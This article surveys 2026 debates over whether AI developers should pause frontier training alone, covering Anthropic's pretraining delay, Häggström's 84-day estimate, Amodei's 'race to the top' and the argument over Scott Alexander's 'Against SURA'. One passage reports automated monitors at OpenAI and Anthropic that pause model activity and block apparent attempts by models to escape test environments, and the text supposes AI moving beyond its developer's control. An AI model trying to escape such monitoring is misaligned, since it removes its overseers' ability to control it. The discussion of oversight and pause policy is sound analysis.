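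Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay slows the field by only two or three days. Even if rivals do not slow down, Anthropic can use the full six weeks to strengthen security before the new model's weights exist, making them harder to steal.

For the same reason, the delay may set Anthropic back less than it seems to. Amodei says six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gives up only a few days of progress. Investors did not seem alarmed. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading after the news, although share prices can move for many reasons.

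None of these steps binds other developers, and Anthropic could abandon them. Anthropic once committed to pausing alone under certain conditions but later removed that commitment, as Zarkesh (2026) points out in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in 2026, attributes the change to competitive pressure.

### Häggström's 84 days

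Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In his comparison with a car in fog, he now puts the speed after Amodei's slowdown at 85 km/h instead of 50.

His calculation supposes that once AI begins to build its own successors, six more generations of Claude will take it beyond Anthropic's control. Waiting 14 days for each generation gains 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. The result rests on several assumptions:

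- There are six generations left. Häggström thinks this may be a gross overestimate, and with three there would be only 42 days to gain.
- Capabilities do not advance at all during each wait.
- No unused methods or hardware build up during the wait and speed up the next generation.
- No other developer gets there first.

The second assumption is very generous to Anthropic, because its researchers can keep working with older models. This probably explains why Lifland's estimates of two and four weeks are so much lower than 84 days. On Häggström's assumptions, a 90-day wait would gain 540 days, so his calculation also supports a longer wait.

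Häggström objects more strongly to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless rivals do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The principle is hard to dispute if the company's restraint would delay the disaster. If a rival would cause the same disaster a month later, stopping would still be right on Häggström's view, but it would gain only that month.

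Amodei accepts part of this principle. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Part of his disagreement with Häggström is therefore about how dangerous AI has to be before a company must stop alone.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful by competing with them. The company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it works, and rivals then copy the practice because they want to attract the same employees and customers. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

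Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence.

Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence over others when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead.

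Zarkesh thinks the downsides of Anthropic's work at the frontier have become too great. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Its models pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on the same goal. They also helped Chinese developers, who trained their own models on Claude's outputs.

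According to Zarkesh, a company that justifies its lead by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, because its own part in the race would be harder to defend if they turned out to be responsible. In the game above, this would make A underestimate the chance that B will slow down, and so race when it should not. Zarkesh cannot measure how much Anthropic has sped up AI progress, and gives the company a great deal of credit for its recent restraint.

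In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res, is unsure whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is confident that a company that takes on this responsibility must do everything in its power to change the situation that forces it to race.

### Have rivals copied each other's restraint?

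Companies have copied each other's safety policies, at least on paper. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's policy was not the only influence, because the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy, still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

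Companies can copy weaker standards too. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Fortune (2026) reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had tools that monitor a model's actions and can stop it automatically. OpenAI's tool alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's tool blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. The companies may have built similar tools because they were worried about the same incidents, not because one copied the other.

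There is less evidence that companies slow down because a rival has. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours of Amodei's first essay, according to Parekh, but agreeing required nothing of them. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that same month, after a security incident of its own. Anthropic's pretraining delay came two months later, so if either company copied the other, Anthropic copied OpenAI.

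In the clearest exchange, OpenAI published its pretraining losses without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", since companies guard these figures closely. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later. Rivals can evidently respond quickly to a gesture they can see, but publishing a chart is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run.

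### The argument over SURA

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA" started a long argument about whether careful companies should stop on their own. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

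Alexander does not oppose a pause. His first choice, Plan A, is for every country and company to stop together. He doubts that this will happen, so he also wants to protect Plan C, which Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises as follows:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and build as large a lead as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
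3. They spend their lead on making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving comes from Plan C. If the careful companies stopped today and their best people left, nobody could carry it out.

Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point and agrees that Plan A will probably fail. But he denies that people have to choose between the plans, because resignations and public warnings could help both. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

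Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C is hard to tell apart from ordinary racing. Any company that believes it is the good one can use the same argument to go faster. Alexander wrote in earlier essays that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Buterin argues that Plan C fails this test, because if every company followed it, they would all race.

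Alexander replied that he does want the companies to bargain, but that the better side need not surrender if bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026) quotes these comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers a different one. A company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one, and Pace asks whether its employees should stay.

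Pace's comparison fits better if the careful company probably can't control what it builds. Ukraine would be safer if it won its war, but a company that won the race to build an AI it couldn't control would cause the disaster itself. If careful development greatly reduces the danger, Alexander's comparisons fit better.

### What each side assumes

Alexander assumes that rivals would carry on and take the lead. Mowshowitz replies that every advance by a careful company uses up time that everyone needs. Suppose the leader is 12 months from building a dangerous model and its closest rival is a month behind. If the leader stopped and the rival kept its pace, the rival would build the model in 13 months. If losing its main competitor also slowed the rival by a tenth, it would take about 14 and a half months.

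A short lead weakens both sides' arguments. If a rival is only a month behind, a company gains little time by stopping alone, but Plan C would also leave it only a month for final safety work.

**What influence the leader would lose.** Supporters of Plan C think a company needs strong models to attract researchers, impress governments and bring rivals into an agreement. This is plausible, but a company that stopped training would not lose all its influence at once, since it could still sell its existing models and publish safety research. Influence is also of little use if the company never risks its position to use it. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic required before accepting any risk of falling behind.

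Supporters of SURA expect a public stop to convince people and governments that the danger is real. A company that gave up billions of dollars would be more believable than one that published another warning. Alexander thinks SURA would harm even the chances of a global pause. Rivals might see a stop as an opportunity, or suspect that the company had run into technical trouble. No frontier company has tried a complete stop, so there is no direct evidence about which reaction would be strongest.

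### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and invites others to improve the definition. If the others do not pause too, it resumes training.

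This resembles the one-round attempt in the game. The company risks a limited part of its lead to find out whether its rivals will follow, and it keeps the researchers it would need for Plan C. Lifland favours a similar approach for the whole United States. The country would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious about an agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume their research, as slowly as they could without losing.

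Irving warns that a conditional pause may be no easier to obtain than a simple one. The company has to decide whether its rivals have slowed down, often from ambiguous evidence, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they have not. Outside evaluators could make the decision easier if the company set the terms in advance. For example, it might stop training for six weeks and promise six more each time the evaluators confirmed that its two closest rivals had also stopped.
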